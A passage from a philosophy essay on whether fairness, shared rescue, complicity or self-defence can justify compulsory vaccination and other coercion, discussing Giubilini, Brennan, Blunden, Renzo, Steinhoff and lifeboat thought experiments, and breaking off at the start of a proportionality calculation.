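Vaccination is a simpler test of the fair-share argument, because the burden is small and nearly the same for everyone. In simple models, an epidemic shrinks once a fraction 1 − 1/*R*₀ of the population is immune, where *R*₀ is the number of people each infected person would infect if no one were immune. For a disease with an *R*₀ of 15, that fraction is about 93%. If the vaccine works in 97% of people, about 96% of the population must receive it. Bullen, Heriot and Jamrozik (2023), in *Herd immunity,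 vaccination and moral obligation*, warn that real thresholds are less exact, because people do not mix at random and transmission changes with the seasons.

Herd immunity protects babies too young to be vaccinated, people whose immune systems are too weak for the vaccine, and people in whom the vaccine doesn't work. It is a public good, meaning nobody can prevent others from benefiting, and one person's benefit does not reduce anyone else's.

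Giubilini and colleagues argue that a group has a collective duty to achieve herd immunity if it can do so with only a small burden on each member. For most people the burden is a visit to the doctor, an injection and a very small risk of side effects. Fairness then requires each member to take on a similar burden by getting vaccinated, even if one more vaccination hardly changes the level of immunity. People for whom the vaccine is dangerous are exempt, because their burden would be much greater than everyone else's.

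The argument from sharing a rescue differs from an objection to free riding. Suppose a community has no herd immunity against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. Someone who refuses the vaccine is not free riding, because there is no herd immunity to benefit from, but she is still failing to help create it. Giubilini and colleagues also discuss polio outbreaks in which health workers ask people who have already had the injected vaccine to take the oral one, which contains a weakened virus that can spread to others and immunize them. People who agree gain almost nothing themselves, so they would have no duty to help based on free riding, but they might have one based on sharing a rescue.

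The obvious objection is that fairness could require people to make pointless contributions. If too few people vaccinate to reach herd immunity, it seems strange to insist that one person do her share. Giubilini and colleagues reply that an unvaccinated person can always infect somebody. They also suggest that people should pay their fair share of tax even when many others don't, though they admit that this duty would be weak and would get weaker as more people fail to pay.

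Their first reply is better, but it appeals to the expected harm of not vaccinating rather than to fairness. The two arguments complement each other, because the appeal to expected harm is most persuasive when few people are immune and an outbreak is likely, while the appeal to fairness is most persuasive when nearly everyone is vaccinated and the remaining risk is small.

Bullen and colleagues think much of the debate is confused because "herd immunity" can mean the threshold at which an epidemic starts to shrink, the proportion of people who are immune, or the protection that immune people give to others. They consider three ways a duty to vaccinate might depend on the level of immunity. The table compares these with the argument from fair shares.

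| What the duty depends on | Immunity below the threshold, with cases still occurring | Immunity above the threshold, with cases still occurring | No local transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the threshold | A special duty | No special duty | No special duty |
| Reducing risk to others | Strongest | Slightly weaker just above the threshold | Weaker still |
| Eliminating the disease | A duty | A duty | No duty |
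| Doing a fair share | A duty, but weaker if many others refuse | A duty | A duty to help preserve immunity |

They favour basing the duty on reducing risk, because crossing the threshold makes little immediate difference. Just below it, 100 infected people might infect 101 others, and just above it they might infect 99. The fair-share argument can accept this, since people can share the work of reducing a risk even if there is no exact point at which they succeed. It also explains why parents should keep vaccinating their children after measles has disappeared locally. Without new vaccinations, immunity would fall and a traveller could bring the disease back.

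The fair-share argument is harder to make for COVID-19 vaccination. Bullen and colleagues point out the vaccines protect well against severe illness, but protect against infection only partially and for several months. A vaccinated person may therefore only delay infecting others, and someone who meets many people is likely to catch the virus from one of them anyway. If even universal vaccination can only postpone most infections, there is much less of a common rescue to contribute to. A delay could still save lives if hospitals were about to fill up, but only if people got vaccinated early enough for the vaccine to take effect before demand for beds peaked. This reason to get vaccinated would also be weaker for people unlikely to need a hospital bed.

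### Vaccine refusal as tax evasion

A duty to vaccinate does not settle whether the state may enforce it. In *An Argument for Compulsory Vaccination*, Giubilini (2019) argues that refusing certain vaccines should be illegal, like tax evasion. He distinguishes this from mandatory vaccination, under which the state withholds something valuable from those who refuse. For example, many American public schools do not admit unvaccinated children, and Australia withholds some financial benefits from their parents. He does not propose vaccinating anyone by physical force.

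Giubilini turns to fairness because he thinks the danger to others is not always great enough to justify compulsion. The philosopher Jessica Flanigan has compared going unvaccinated to firing a gun at random in a public place. Giubilini answers that when nearly everyone is immune, going unvaccinated is more like firing among people in good bulletproof jackets. Compulsion is also not always necessary, since the United Kingdom reached 95% coverage for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine in 2017 without any coercive policy.

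One person's taxes also make little difference, yet most people think the state should make her pay them. Giubilini explains this by saying that taxation supports essential public goods at a cost most people can afford, and that fairness requires each person to contribute. Compulsion reassures those who contribute that others are doing the same. He thinks all this is also true of measles vaccination.

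Giubilini accepts that vaccination carries a medical risk that taxation does not, but thinks the additional risk is tiny. Suppose a country has 700,000 births a year, and compulsion raises coverage by 2.5 percentage points, or 17,500 children a year. If one child in a million has a serious reaction, the policy would cause one about every 57 years. He also thinks that victims should receive compensation. His argument is weaker for diseases with a lower herd immunity threshold, because compelling everyone would expose many more people to the risk than herd immunity requires.

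The main objection is that a state should use the least restrictive policy that works. Giubilini replies that the policy has two aims, herd immunity and fairness, and that only compulsion is likely to achieve both. This makes the necessity condition too easy to meet, because if the aim is for everyone to contribute, a rule that makes everyone contribute will be the least restrictive way to achieve it. The condition limits the coercion people may use to avert a *harm*, so Giubilini has to show that an unfair distribution of vaccinations is itself serious enough to justify coercion. He supports this mainly by analogy with taxation.

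The comparison between tax evasion and vaccine refusal has a weakness. Tax evasion means other people must pay slightly more or receive slightly less, but when someone refuses a measles vaccine in a well-protected country, nobody else needs a second injection because of it. She enjoys an exemption that others do not have but has not measurably increased their burden.

Giubilini also considers a lottery that would exempt as many people as herd immunity allows, perhaps 2% of the population. He concedes that this would be better than compelling everyone, but only if people would accept a similar lottery for taxes, which he doubts. But a government that can do without 2% of its revenue can reduce everyone's tax bill by 2%, while it can't give everyone 98% of an injection, so a lottery makes more sense for vaccination than for taxes.

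### When other rescuers do nothing

A rescue is often easier to divide than a course of vaccinations, but some rescuers may then leave their share to the others. Miller thinks that when several people could rescue someone, the responsibility belongs to all of them until a fair procedure assigns each a share. Each must then do her share as a matter of justice. If the others fail to do theirs, she has a reason, and sometimes a humanitarian duty, to do more, but not a duty of justice.

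*Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (Finley, 2023) describes six drowning children and three potential rescuers: Smith, Jones and the narrator, here called Clara. Each can easily save two children, and could save three with more effort. Clara saves two, sees that Smith and Jones are not going to help, and saves a third before it is too late for the rest.

On Miller's view, justice required Clara to save only two children. If others may enforce only duties of justice, they could have forced Smith and Jones into the water, but could not have made Clara go back for the third child. This is hard to accept, since that child was in as much danger as the first two and did nothing to reduce her claim to help. Finley thinks that Clara must do at least some of the others' work. This is unfair to her, but Smith and Jones are responsible for that. They wrong both the children they fail to save and Clara,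 whom they leave with an extra burden.

Jones might reply that he added nothing to Clara's burden. If he alone had helped, he and Clara would have saved three children each, so she would have had just as much to do. Smith can say the same. Finley answers that both men were unwilling to help, and that their unwillingness together was enough to leave Clara with more than her share. To explain why Jones's unwillingness matters, Finley imagines a poisoned man who needs two ingredients for an antidote. Smith has one and selfishly keeps it. Jones is not responsible for the man's death if he rushes over with the other, but if he keeps it, both are responsible, although neither could have saved the man alone.

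This is persuasive as an account of blame, but it is less clear what Clara can demand from Smith and Jones, particularly when people can choose among several rescues. Finley discusses Italy, which began a naval rescue programme after more than three hundred migrants died near the island of Lampedusa in 2013. It reportedly rescued some 200,000 people in the year it ran, and Italy asked the rest of the European Union to share the cost. Finley imagines that France does nothing and Italy complains. If France then starts helping Bulgaria with an equally valuable rescue, he thinks Italy no longer has a complaint against France, even though Italy has as much work as before. So Italy was entitled to expect France to do its part somewhere, but France did not necessarily owe that part to Italy.

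### Whether unfairness alone justifies force

In version C of the lifeboat, there is only one rescue, and fifteen people are already rowing. The boat will reach land without help from the other five, so the idle passengers have not endangered anyone, but they have left each rower with a third more work than if all twenty had taken turns.

The rowers may blame those who don't row. They may also exclude them from some benefits, such as a reward for bringing the boat home, but they cannot put them overboard, because that would be grossly disproportionate. Excluding an unvaccinated child from school raises a different problem, because the child loses her education over her parents' decision.

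A defender of force can point out that the law protects people from unfairness even when they are not in danger. Courts make debtors pay even when the creditor is rich and will hardly notice the money. If Mara, who is one of the five, owes the rowers her turn, perhaps they may collect it in the same way. Nozick would object that she never agreed to the debt. But the rowers are saving her life, while the neighbors in his example only provide entertainment over a public-address system, so Klosko's reasons for requiring a contribution are much stronger here.

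Even so, the analogy with debt is a better argument for charging Mara than for forcing her to row. English and American courts will usually order someone who breaks a contract to pay damages, but they rarely force her to perform personal work. The rowers could charge Mara for the work she left to them and collect the money after they land. This is still coercion if she faces a penalty for not paying, but it is much less intrusive than forcing her to row at gunpoint. Since everyone will reach land anyway, the rowers must weigh the force they use against the extra rowing it would spare them, rather than against the twenty lives aboard.

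A charge would be unfair if rich passengers could easily afford it and poor ones could not. The rowers could make it depend on income, or let Mara do equivalent work later, as conscientious objectors to military service are often required to do. But if rowing carried a serious risk of death, money could not compensate the family of a rower who died because Mara would not take her turn. The argument for making everyone share the risk itself would then be stronger.

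Fairness is more useful in version B, where somebody must be forced to row. Mara can no longer object merely that the others could force a different three, because she owes a share of the work too. If the eight refusers share the three missing oars, each rows half as much as she would if all twenty took turns. Making them row the other half would spare the twelve volunteers some work but wouldn't make anyone safer. For that second half, the volunteers are in the same position as the rowers in version C, and a charge is again easier to justify than force.

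A similar limit applies to compulsory vaccination. Giubilini rejects a tax on people who refuse because he fears that too few would then get vaccinated. This is a good objection when herd immunity is at risk, but it rests on the danger of an outbreak, not on fairness. Where coverage is high and likely to stay high, a modest charge or some other contribution to public health could meet the demand for fairness without making refusal illegal. But an unvaccinated person may also pass on the disease herself, and under Brennan's clean hands principle, the main reason for compelling her is that she takes part in imposing that risk.

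## Taking part in a shared harm

A person who refuses a vaccine may endanger others, and so may the owner of a heavy trunk in an overloaded lifeboat. Even libertarians would let people stop an aggressor by force. If those who take part in a collective harm are enough like aggressors, a defender of coercion may not need the duty of easy rescue.

But the resemblance is imperfect. The lifeboat can carry fifteen trunks, and the passengers have brought twenty. Each owner can say that her trunk endangers nobody, because the boat would float with only her trunk aboard and would sink under the other nineteen without it.

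### Harms that build up

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg called harms of this kind accumulative. Kernohan explains in *Rights against Polluters* that many people's actions together cause an accumulative harm, although no single person's action would be enough to. One car does not emit enough exhaust to hurt anyone, but many cars can make a city's air unhealthy.

Accumulative harms are awkward for John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over a competent adult against her will only "to prevent harm to others". *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* distinguishes two readings of this principle. The narrower reading allows society to restrict only conduct that is itself harmful, while the wider one also allows it to restrict harmless conduct if that would prevent harm.

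If we consider one driver at a time, both readings protect her from coercion, because her car does no harm and keeping it off the road would prevent none. The wider reading does permit a rule for all drivers, since the rule would clean the air. But it would also permit forcing a swimmer lying on a beach to save someone from drowning, because this would prevent a death even though lying there is harmless. It therefore removes the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it. The narrower reading keeps that distinction, but it applies to the drivers only if we treat all their driving as one harmful activity, and we would then have to explain why each driver is responsible for the harm they do together. Edwards points out in *Harm Principles* that philosophers have defended many different harm principles, and that many objections apply only to some of them.

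Kernohan argues that appealing to the rights of the people who breathe the air cannot justify protecting them from pollution that is both accumulative and public. He reaches this conclusion for H. L. A. Hart's theory, on which a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty, and for the theories of David Lyons and Joseph Raz, on which rights protect people's interests. He concludes that regulation should aim to prevent harm to people's interests rather than to protect their rights. One difficulty with appealing to rights is that if a resident with asthma had a right against each driver, she could ban every car in the city, but if she has no right against any of them, it is unclear whom she has a right against.

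The problem is worst for libertarians, who define wrongs as violations of people's rights over their bodies and property. The Mises Institute's *Property Rights and the Pollution Problem* discusses a puzzle from David Friedman about trespass by single photons and molecules of carbon dioxide. If one molecule violates a neighbour's rights, hardly anyone may do anything without the neighbours' consent. If it does not, it is hard to see how a trillion molecules could violate those rights when each came from a different person.

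### Kutz on complicity

Christopher Kutz, a philosopher at Berkeley, denies that people are accountable only for harms to which they make a difference. In *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, Levine writes that people grow up assuming they are accountable for a harm only if their actions made a difference to it and they could control whether it happened. When a group does something terrible, each member may be able to say truthfully that she made no difference and had no control.

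Kutz (2000), in *Complicitous Accountability*, takes the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945 as his main example. He holds that everyone who took part is implicated in the firestorm, though the city would presumably have burned even if any one crew had not flown. In his view, they are implicated because each had a *participatory intention*, an intention to do their part in something people do together.

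Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, explains the idea with Kutz's example of a picnic. One friend buys the wine and the other buys the cheese for a picnic they plan to have together. Each can say "I bought it" of one item, but only "we had it" of the picnic. A member of a bomber crew can likewise say only that "we" burned Dresden. Under Kutz's Complicity Principle, a person is accountable for what a group does if she intentionally takes part, regardless of how much difference she makes. This would explain why Parfit's harmless torturers act wrongly, provided they intend to torture the victims together.

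People who take part in a harm often describe their own role as narrowly as they can. Kutz imagines an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines, and Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings whose laboratory is funded by the US Defense Department. Miriam's work will probably end up in weapons, but she says she only works in the lab. Kutz thinks both are complicit, and that Miriam can't psychologically sustain her excuse, because her daily work makes sense only as part of the larger project.

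Pauer-Studer objects that some people can deceive themselves well enough to keep up such an excuse indefinitely. She would instead ask whether a person's account of their job is coherent, given the rules and aims of the institution they work for. This test is better because it does not make someone less complicit for being better at self-deception.

Others doubt that anyone can be complicit without contributing to the harm. Gardner argues in *Complicity and causality* that accomplices do make a difference, but through the people they help. For example, a lookout who steals nothing may give the burglar the confidence to go in. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* defends a weaker condition, that a person must be causally involved in the harm, and argues that she can be involved even when others would have caused it without her. Wright's test of causation shows how that could be true,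 since it counts all seven polluters in his example as causes although none was needed.

Kutz's principle fits bomber crews and companies better than drivers or people who refuse vaccines. Drivers are going to different places and do not share the aim of dirtying the air. One could extend the principle to people who knowingly contribute to a harm, but then a common purpose no longer explains why each is accountable for what the others do.

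Even where the principle fits, it does not show that anyone may use force. Kutz calls intentional participation a "threshold condition" for accountability. A participant is accountable in some form, but the appropriate response depends on how she, her victims and any onlookers are related. The victims may resent her, and she may owe them an apology or compensation, but whether others may coerce her is a separate question.

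### Brennan's case for compulsory vaccination

Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, argues that participation can justify force. Brennan (2016), in *A libertarian case for mandatory vaccination*, sets out to persuade the people least likely to agree, on the grounds that if even libertarians should accept compulsory vaccination, the case for it must be very strong. He therefore cannot appeal to the common good. Libertarians hold that only individuals have moral obligations, that others may coerce a person only to prevent her from wrongfully harming someone, and that governments must follow the same moral rules as everyone else. His argument has five steps:

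1. It would be wrong to join a firing squad that is certain to kill an innocent child anyway, and others may use force to stop someone from joining.
2. The clean hands principle explains why. People must not take part in a group's unjust imposition of harm or risk, even if their own part changes nothing, and others may sometimes enforce this duty.
3. People who refuse vaccines together impose an unjust risk of disease on others.
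4. This is one of the cases in which others may enforce the duty.
5. Therefore a government may force people to accept certain vaccines.

In Brennan's firing squad example, ten sharpshooters are about to kill a child. They have trained so that their bullets arrive at the same moment, and any one bullet would be fatal. A bystander who cannot stop them is invited to take an eleventh shot. Brennan expects nearly everyone to agree that the bystander must refuse, even though the child will die either way.

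He also imagines a fascist party that wants to censor its opponents without giving libertarians grounds to complain. Whenever it shuts down a website, it has a team of censors act simultaneously, so that no individual censor is necessary. If a person did wrong only when her act was necessary for the harm, the party could make any crime permissible by assigning more people to commit it. This is a strong argument against that view, regardless of one's view of vaccines.

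Step 3 needs an account of which risks are unjust, because driving to work also endangers other people. Brennan borrows the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's view that a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed to it. Careful driving usually meets this condition, since most people gain from having roads, but planting a bomb with a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploding does not. Refusing a vaccine seems closer to planting the bomb, because a baby too young for vaccination gains nothing from a neighbour's refusal.

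In step 4, Brennan claims only that the duty is enforceable in this case. Part of his reason is that refusers impose an undue risk on others, which even a libertarian government may prevent. He also considers whether governments can be trusted with this power. According to Georgetown University's *Mandatory, Government-enforced Vaccinations are Crucial to Avoid Disaster*, he argues that compulsory vaccination has historically worked extremely well and that governments have made relatively minor mistakes in carrying it out.

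In *The libertarian case reconsidered*, Ming-Jui Yeh objects that the clean hands principle does not distinguish between greater and smaller risks. Many everyday activities, such as smoking near other people, are harmful when enough people do them, and Yeh fears that the principle would let governments restrict them in ways that no libertarian could accept. The proportionality condition partly answers this objection, because it permits less force against smaller risks. But then the principle identifies only who is taking part in a harm, and the proportionality condition must determine whether anyone may coerce them.

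### Blunden's objection

The firing squad may be a poor analogy for vaccine refusal. Charlie Blunden (2018), in *Libertarianism and Collective Action*, points out that each sharpshooter's shot would kill the child by itself. A libertarian can therefore condemn the eleventh shooter without accepting the clean hands principle. She needs only what Blunden calls the individual sufficiency principle, which forbids acts sufficient to cause harm and which others may sometimes enforce. This principle also suits libertarians better, because it concerns only what each shooter does to the child. But it does not cover vaccine refusal, because no single refusal is enough to cause an outbreak.

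The table applies Blunden's distinction to several cases. "Needed" means the harm would not have happened without that act or refusal, given what everyone else did.

| Case | Acts or refusals | How many are enough for the harm | Is one enough? | Is any particular one needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennan's firing squad | 10 shots | 1 | Yes | No |
| Lifeboat, version A | 5 refusals | 1 | Yes | No |
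| Lifeboat, version B | 8 refusals | 6 | No | No |
| Overloaded lifeboat | 20 trunks | 16 | No | No |

Blunden's principle would cover the firing squad and, if refusing to row can count as causing harm, version A. It would not cover Mara in version B or the trunk owners, although every passenger may die in those cases too.

The objection is less damaging than it looks, because whether an act is sufficient depends on which other conditions are assumed. Blunden describes an unvaccinated person, A, who catches a disease and infects another unvaccinated person, E. E then infects J, who was unable to get the vaccine. Blunden says that E's refusal was not sufficient to infect J, since A also had to be unvaccinated. But a sharpshooter's bullet is not sufficient either, unless somebody has loaded the rifle and the child is standing in front of it. Once A is infectious, E's refusal completes the chain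 of infection in much the same way. In this simplified example, vaccinating either A or E would have protected J. Blunden makes a stronger point when he adds that in real populations a disease can reach the same victim by many routes.

Blunden thinks Brennan needs a better example, and he supplies one without rejecting the clean hands principle. Many people independently enjoy sending small parcels of code to a stranger's website. One parcel does nothing, but enough of them may break the website. Nobody intends the damage, and no single sender is necessary or sufficient for it. If it is still wrong to be the sender who takes the total past the safe limit, the clean hands principle explains why.

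A libertarian could reply that each sender already violates the owner's rights by accessing the website without permission. Blunden answers that on this view nobody would be allowed to light a bonfire, because a little harmless smoke might drift over the neighbour's fence. This is the same difficulty as Friedman's problem of the single molecule.

### When compulsion may begin and when it must stop

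Blunden concludes that the principle justifies compulsion only when refusers together impose a risk on others. When nearly everyone is vaccinated, another refusal adds almost no risk to anyone except the refuser, so a libertarian has no ground for coercion. A libertarian can justify coercion once immunity falls below the herd immunity threshold, but only until compulsion restores it to that level.

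Blunden applies this to measles in *Getting libertarians on board with mandatory vaccination*, citing an estimate that 95% of a population must receive two doses of the vaccine to prevent transmission. In the United States, 91.9% of infants had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine in 2015, and in Italy, France, Greece and Romania full coverage was 84% or less in 2016. By his test, libertarians should have supported compulsory vaccination in all five countries.

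In America, about eight infants in every hundred were unvaccinated, and the country was about three per hundred short of the herd immunity threshold. The proportions are nearly the same in version B of the lifeboat, where eight people refuse and the boat needs three of them. If the government must stop once it restores herd immunity, it may compel about three in every eight refusers and must leave the other five alone. All eight were taking part in the harm at the start, so none can object that she had no part in it. But the principle does not determine which three the government should compel, or whether it should hold a lottery.

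If a government stopped compelling vaccination at 95% coverage, parents would also have a reason to wait, since anyone who held out long enough could avoid the vaccine. Coverage might then fall again, and compulsion would have to resume. A permanent law would avoid this, but much of the time it would coerce people who were not yet imposing a collective risk, which Blunden's argument does not justify.

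Blunden is inconsistent about when compulsion may start. In the body of his paper and in the shorter article, he allows it only after immunity has fallen below the threshold, but in the paper's conclusion he allows it when immunity is *approaching* the threshold. Waiting until immunity has fallen that far is more consistent for a libertarian, but by then an outbreak may have begun. Acting early makes more sense if nobody knows exactly where the threshold is, because the refusers may already be imposing a risk. But this justification depends on the probability of harm, not on crossing a definite line. Bullen and colleagues point out that little changes at the line itself, which also suggests that Blunden gives it too much importance.

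### Renzo's argument from self-defence

Massimo Renzo also wants a justification that libertarians can accept, but for the state as a whole. He argues that people may use force in self-defence against anyone who is morally responsible for posing an unjust threat to them. He then argues that people who refuse to submit to a state's authority pose such a threat to their neighbours, and concludes that others may force them to submit.

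Renzo's original boat case, which has the same numbers as version A, supports the first part of this argument. All twenty passengers must row, but five refuse because they wrongly believe the current will carry the boat to shore. Renzo holds that the other fifteen may force them to row.

The five are a threat because their added weight keeps the other fifteen from rowing the boat to land. Although they did not choose to be aboard, they chose not to row. By contrast, a strong rower on a passing raft who refuses to join the fifteen leaves them no worse off than if he had not been there. He may be failing in a duty to rescue, but he isn't threatening anyone.

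For Renzo, it also does not matter whether the five are to blame. If they had good reason to trust the current, their mistake partly excuses them, but the others may still force them to row. They are liable to force, meaning that force does not wrong them, because they are responsible for a danger they have no justification for creating.

Renzo thinks that people who reject the state endanger their neighbours in a similar way, even if they are peaceful. Like Wellman, he expects even well-meaning people to quarrel without a government, but he adds that what justice requires is often indeterminate until people settle on one set of rules. For instance, two neighbours who both believe in private property may disagree about whether a house passes to its owner's children. Unless they accept a common rule, one may occupy the house in good faith and the other may regard him as a thief. Wellman describes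 the dangers of life without a state as something from which people rescue one another. Renzo objects that people create those dangers themselves by living close together without common rules.

In Renzo's original boat case, every rower is needed and a single refusal dooms everyone, so the case does not cover version B. In a footnote, Renzo considers a closer case, in which the boat needs only eighteen rowers and five refuse. He would let the other fifteen force the five to do three people's rowing, either by drawing lots for three of them or by making each do three fifths of a full share. In version B, this would mean either choosing three of the eight by lot or requiring three eighths of a full share from each.

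This result is sensible, but it is less clear that self-defence supports it. Steinhoff points out that if the boat needs only three or four of the five, none of them seems to pose a threat individually. They might pose one collectively, but Renzo would then need a theory of how people share responsibility for a collective threat. Kutz's theory would help if the refusers had agreed to hold out together, but not if each prefers to rest. Wright's test is more useful because it does not require a common plan. The self-defence argument therefore needs the same kind of supplement in version B as the rescue argument did.

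### What counts as a threat

Steinhoff's main objection is that Renzo's argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "threat", which could mean someone who will cause unjust harm unless others stop her, someone who probably will, or someone who possibly could. Steinhoff argues that no single sense of the word makes both of Renzo's premises true.

| Meaning of "unjust threat" | Others may use force against people who pose one | People who reject the state pose one |
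|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | False | False |
| Probable harm | True, at least for the sake of argument | False |
| Possible harm | False | True |

In the actual sense, the premise about force fails because of cases like the passengers who beat others on a hunch that turns out to be right. The premise about people who reject the state fails because most people never seriously harm anyone. Steinhoff gives the example of Danes and Swedes, most of whom grow old without unjustly harming their fellow citizens. If anarchists are right that these people have no duty to obey the law, then people can live together safely without such a duty. Renzo could answer that Danes are safe because the state has authority over them, but that is what his argument is supposed to prove.

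A person becomes a threat in the probable sense only when the risk she poses is high enough. Pedestrians may use force to stop a car that has veered out of control, but they may not stop a careful driver, even though she also poses some risk. Most Danes and Swedes never pose that much risk to anyone. Everybody is a threat to everybody else in the possible sense, since anyone might commit a murder someday. But nobody may lock up a neighbour for that reason, and she would still be a possible murderer after submitting to the state.

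Steinhoff also argues that refusing to submit to a state's authority is not a threat in any of these senses, because a moral obligation has no physical effects. Everyone survives if Renzo's five passengers row and dies if they don't, whether or not they have a duty to row. Steinhoff imagines meeting a philosophy professor in a Swedish forest who is known to believe that nobody has a duty to obey the state. A hiker would have no reason to feel safer if the professor promised to obey the law, and the same promise from a serial killer would not make the hiker safer either.

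This is a good objection to Renzo's claim that people may force others to accept a *duty to obey*, but a much weaker one to the claim that they may force others to *act*. Steinhoff himself says that the passengers could set up their rowing scheme simply by making people row. His hiker also meets only one peaceful anarchist, who is as harmless as one trunk in a boat that can carry fifteen. It does not follow that a country where nobody took the law seriously would be equally safe.

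The example of the careful driver has a similar limitation. Suppose each of a million drivers has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a pedestrian in a given year. No pedestrian may force any of them off the road, but together they can be expected to kill ten people. If a lower speed limit would reduce that to seven, it seems reasonable to impose one on all of them, with fines for speeding. Each driver would lose a few minutes a day, and most are also pedestrians some of the time. A risk too small to justify stopping one person may therefore justify a light restriction on everyone who contributes to it.

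### Liable to force, or only to blame

Brennan's firing squad is a strong case for blaming people who take part in a harm, but a weaker case for using force against them. Suppose the only way to keep the eleventh shooter from firing at the child is to break his arm. If he were the only gunman, a passer-by would certainly be justified in doing so. But ten others are about to fire, so breaking his arm would not save the child. Even if each of their rifles had a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all ten would fail is one in a hundred billion billion.

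Brennan could say that the shooter has no right to complain, and that seems correct. He is trying to kill a child, so force may not wrong him. But someone can be liable to force even when there is no good reason to use it, and under the necessity condition, force must avert some harm. One could count the eleventh shot itself as a wrong worth preventing, and many people would feel that a bystander may at least knock the rifle from his hands. It is harder to believe that she may seriously injure him just to keep him from joining a murder that will happen anyway.

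Conversely, force can be justified against people who are not to blame, because blame depends mostly on what they knew and intended, while the case for force depends on what it would prevent. If Renzo's five passengers had excellent reasons to trust the current, as they may have, nobody should blame them, but the others may still force them to row because all twenty will die otherwise.

Participation is most useful for deciding whom to use force against once some force is necessary. In the overloaded lifeboat, five trunks must go over the side. If one passenger brought only a coat, the others should not start with her coat, because she did not help to overload the boat. The trunk owners did, so the passengers may throw over any five trunks without wronging their owners, as long as they choose fairly. None of the five can object that the boat would float just as well if another trunk went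 instead, since she has no better claim to keep hers than the other owners.

Taking part in a harm may also increase what others can demand of a person. The duty of easy rescue would not require a passenger to give up her life savings. But if her savings are in one of the trunks helping to sink the boat, she can hardly insist on keeping them. This argument weakens as the number of contributors grows. A city may require each driver to fit a filter to her car, but since her exhaust is a tiny part of the pollution, it would need a much stronger reason to make her give up her job because she drives to it.

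Once five trunks are overboard, the other fifteen endanger nobody, so the passengers have no defensive reason to throw them out. The owners of those fifteen may still owe something to the five who lost theirs. If each trunk was worth €100, the total loss is €500, and each of the twenty owners could bear €25 of it.

All this assumes that the passengers know how much weight the boat can carry. If they only suspect that twenty trunks are too many, an owner can say that nobody has shown that she is taking part in a harm. The passengers may have to decide whether to take her trunk before they can find out if the boat can carry all twenty.

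## Uncertain catastrophes and the limits of emergency coercion

Neither the trunk's owner nor the passengers who want to throw her trunk into the sea can be sure that the boat is overloaded. A government that closes schools before an epidemic, or orders people out of a valley before a flood, also acts on a forecast that may be wrong. Competent experts may disagree about the forecast when the government has to decide.

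### Facts, evidence and public reasons

Force against an uncertain danger might be justified only if the danger is real, only if the person using force has good evidence that it is, or only if she can give reasons that a reasonable public could accept. The table applies these standards to several situations, assuming that the force would be proportionate and necessary if the danger were real.

| Situation | Facts | Coercer's evidence | What a reasonable public could accept |
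|---|---|---|---|
| Good public evidence, real danger | Force permitted | Force permitted | Force permitted |
| Good public evidence, no danger | Not permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| A hunch that turns out to be right | Permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| Good evidence that the coercer keeps secret, real danger | Permitted | Permitted | Not permitted |
| Experts disagree | Depends on who is right | Depends on the balance of evidence | Disputed |

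Renzo judges his rowers by the facts, but nobody can follow that standard without knowing the facts. In *Uncertain Rights Against Defense*, van der Vossen (2016) imagines that Annie must stop Vince from setting off a bomb that will kill at least a hundred innocent people. She has three ways to stop him. One kills only Vince, one also kills five of the innocent people, and one also kills ninety-five. She knows which one kills five, but she can't tell the other two apart and has no time to find out. Judged by the facts, killing only Vince would be best. But trying to do that would carry a 50% chance of killing ninety-five innocent people, so she should choose the option that kills five. Van der Vossen thinks that if she gambled and was lucky, she would still have acted wrongly.

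In his other main case, Vince's car breaks down and he knocks on Annie's door for help. The police have warned her about an escaped murderer who, unknown to her, is Vince's twin brother. She mistakes Vince for the murderer and attacks him in what she takes to be self-defence. Van der Vossen argues that Annie does nothing wrong. He concludes that Vince has no right against the attack, because if he had one, she would have a duty not to attack him.

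It is hard to believe that Vince lost a right by knocking on a door. Rivera-López and Venezia (2024) argue in *Against the Evidence-Relative View of Liability to Defensive Harm* that the facts determine whether a person is liable to force, even if evidence sometimes determines whether using force is permissible. Van der Vossen thinks that combining these two standards risks incoherence. But a rescuer may borrow a stranger's rowing boat in an emergency without the owner losing his right to it. A government with good evidence may also evacuate a valley that never floods and still owe the residents compensation.

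Good evidence may not justify coercion if only the government has seen it. Many political philosophers hold that a coercive law needs a justification that every reasonable citizen could accept, but they have mostly applied this requirement to moral values. Bellolio (2025), in *The Liberal Duty of Factual Justification*, argues that it should also apply to factual claims. Otherwise a president could refuse to act on climate change because he believes it is a hoax, and nobody could object that he had failed to justify his policy. Some philosophers answer that experts can settle factual disputes, or that such disputes matter less to people than moral ones. Bellolio replies that factual beliefs are often part of people's religion or wider outlook, and that people disagree about which sources of knowledge to trust.

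It is difficult to decide how much scientific agreement to require before a government may use coercion. *Public justification and expert disagreement over non-pharmaceutical interventions for the COVID-19 pandemic* (Dahlquist and Kugelberg, 2021) points out that most early COVID-19 restrictions would have been illegitimate if governments could rely only on claims that scientists generally accept. It cites models suggesting that these restrictions prevented about 3.1 million deaths in eleven European countries by early summer 2020. Dahlquist and Kugelberg would instead let a government rely on a claim if sound research gives the claim some support and there is no expert consensus that it is false. On this view, cities could legitimately disinfect public spaces early in the pandemic, although this cost hundreds of millions of dollars in the New York subway alone and later turned out to be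 largely ineffective.

This is a sensible minimum for a government that has to act quickly, but it excludes very little. Researchers can find some support for many frightening hypotheses, so the proportionality condition, which Dahlquist and Kugelberg also accept, has to rule out most bad policies.

### A proportionality calculation

Suppose a rule imposes a burden *c* on each of *N* people and lowers the probability of a harm of size *H* by *d*. Its expected benefit is *dH* and its total burden is *Nc*, so on the simplest test it is proportionate only if *dH* exceeds *Nc*.

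A hypothetical country of ten million people faces a possible epidemic that would kill 100,000 of them. A strict lockdown would lower the probability of the epidemic from 2% to 1%, and would be as bad for each resident as losing one day of life. If each person who dies loses forty years, or 14,600 days, then *H* is 1.46 billion days. A milder rule that closes only large venues would lower the probability from 2% to 1.2%, and would be as bad for each resident as losing a quarter of a day of life.

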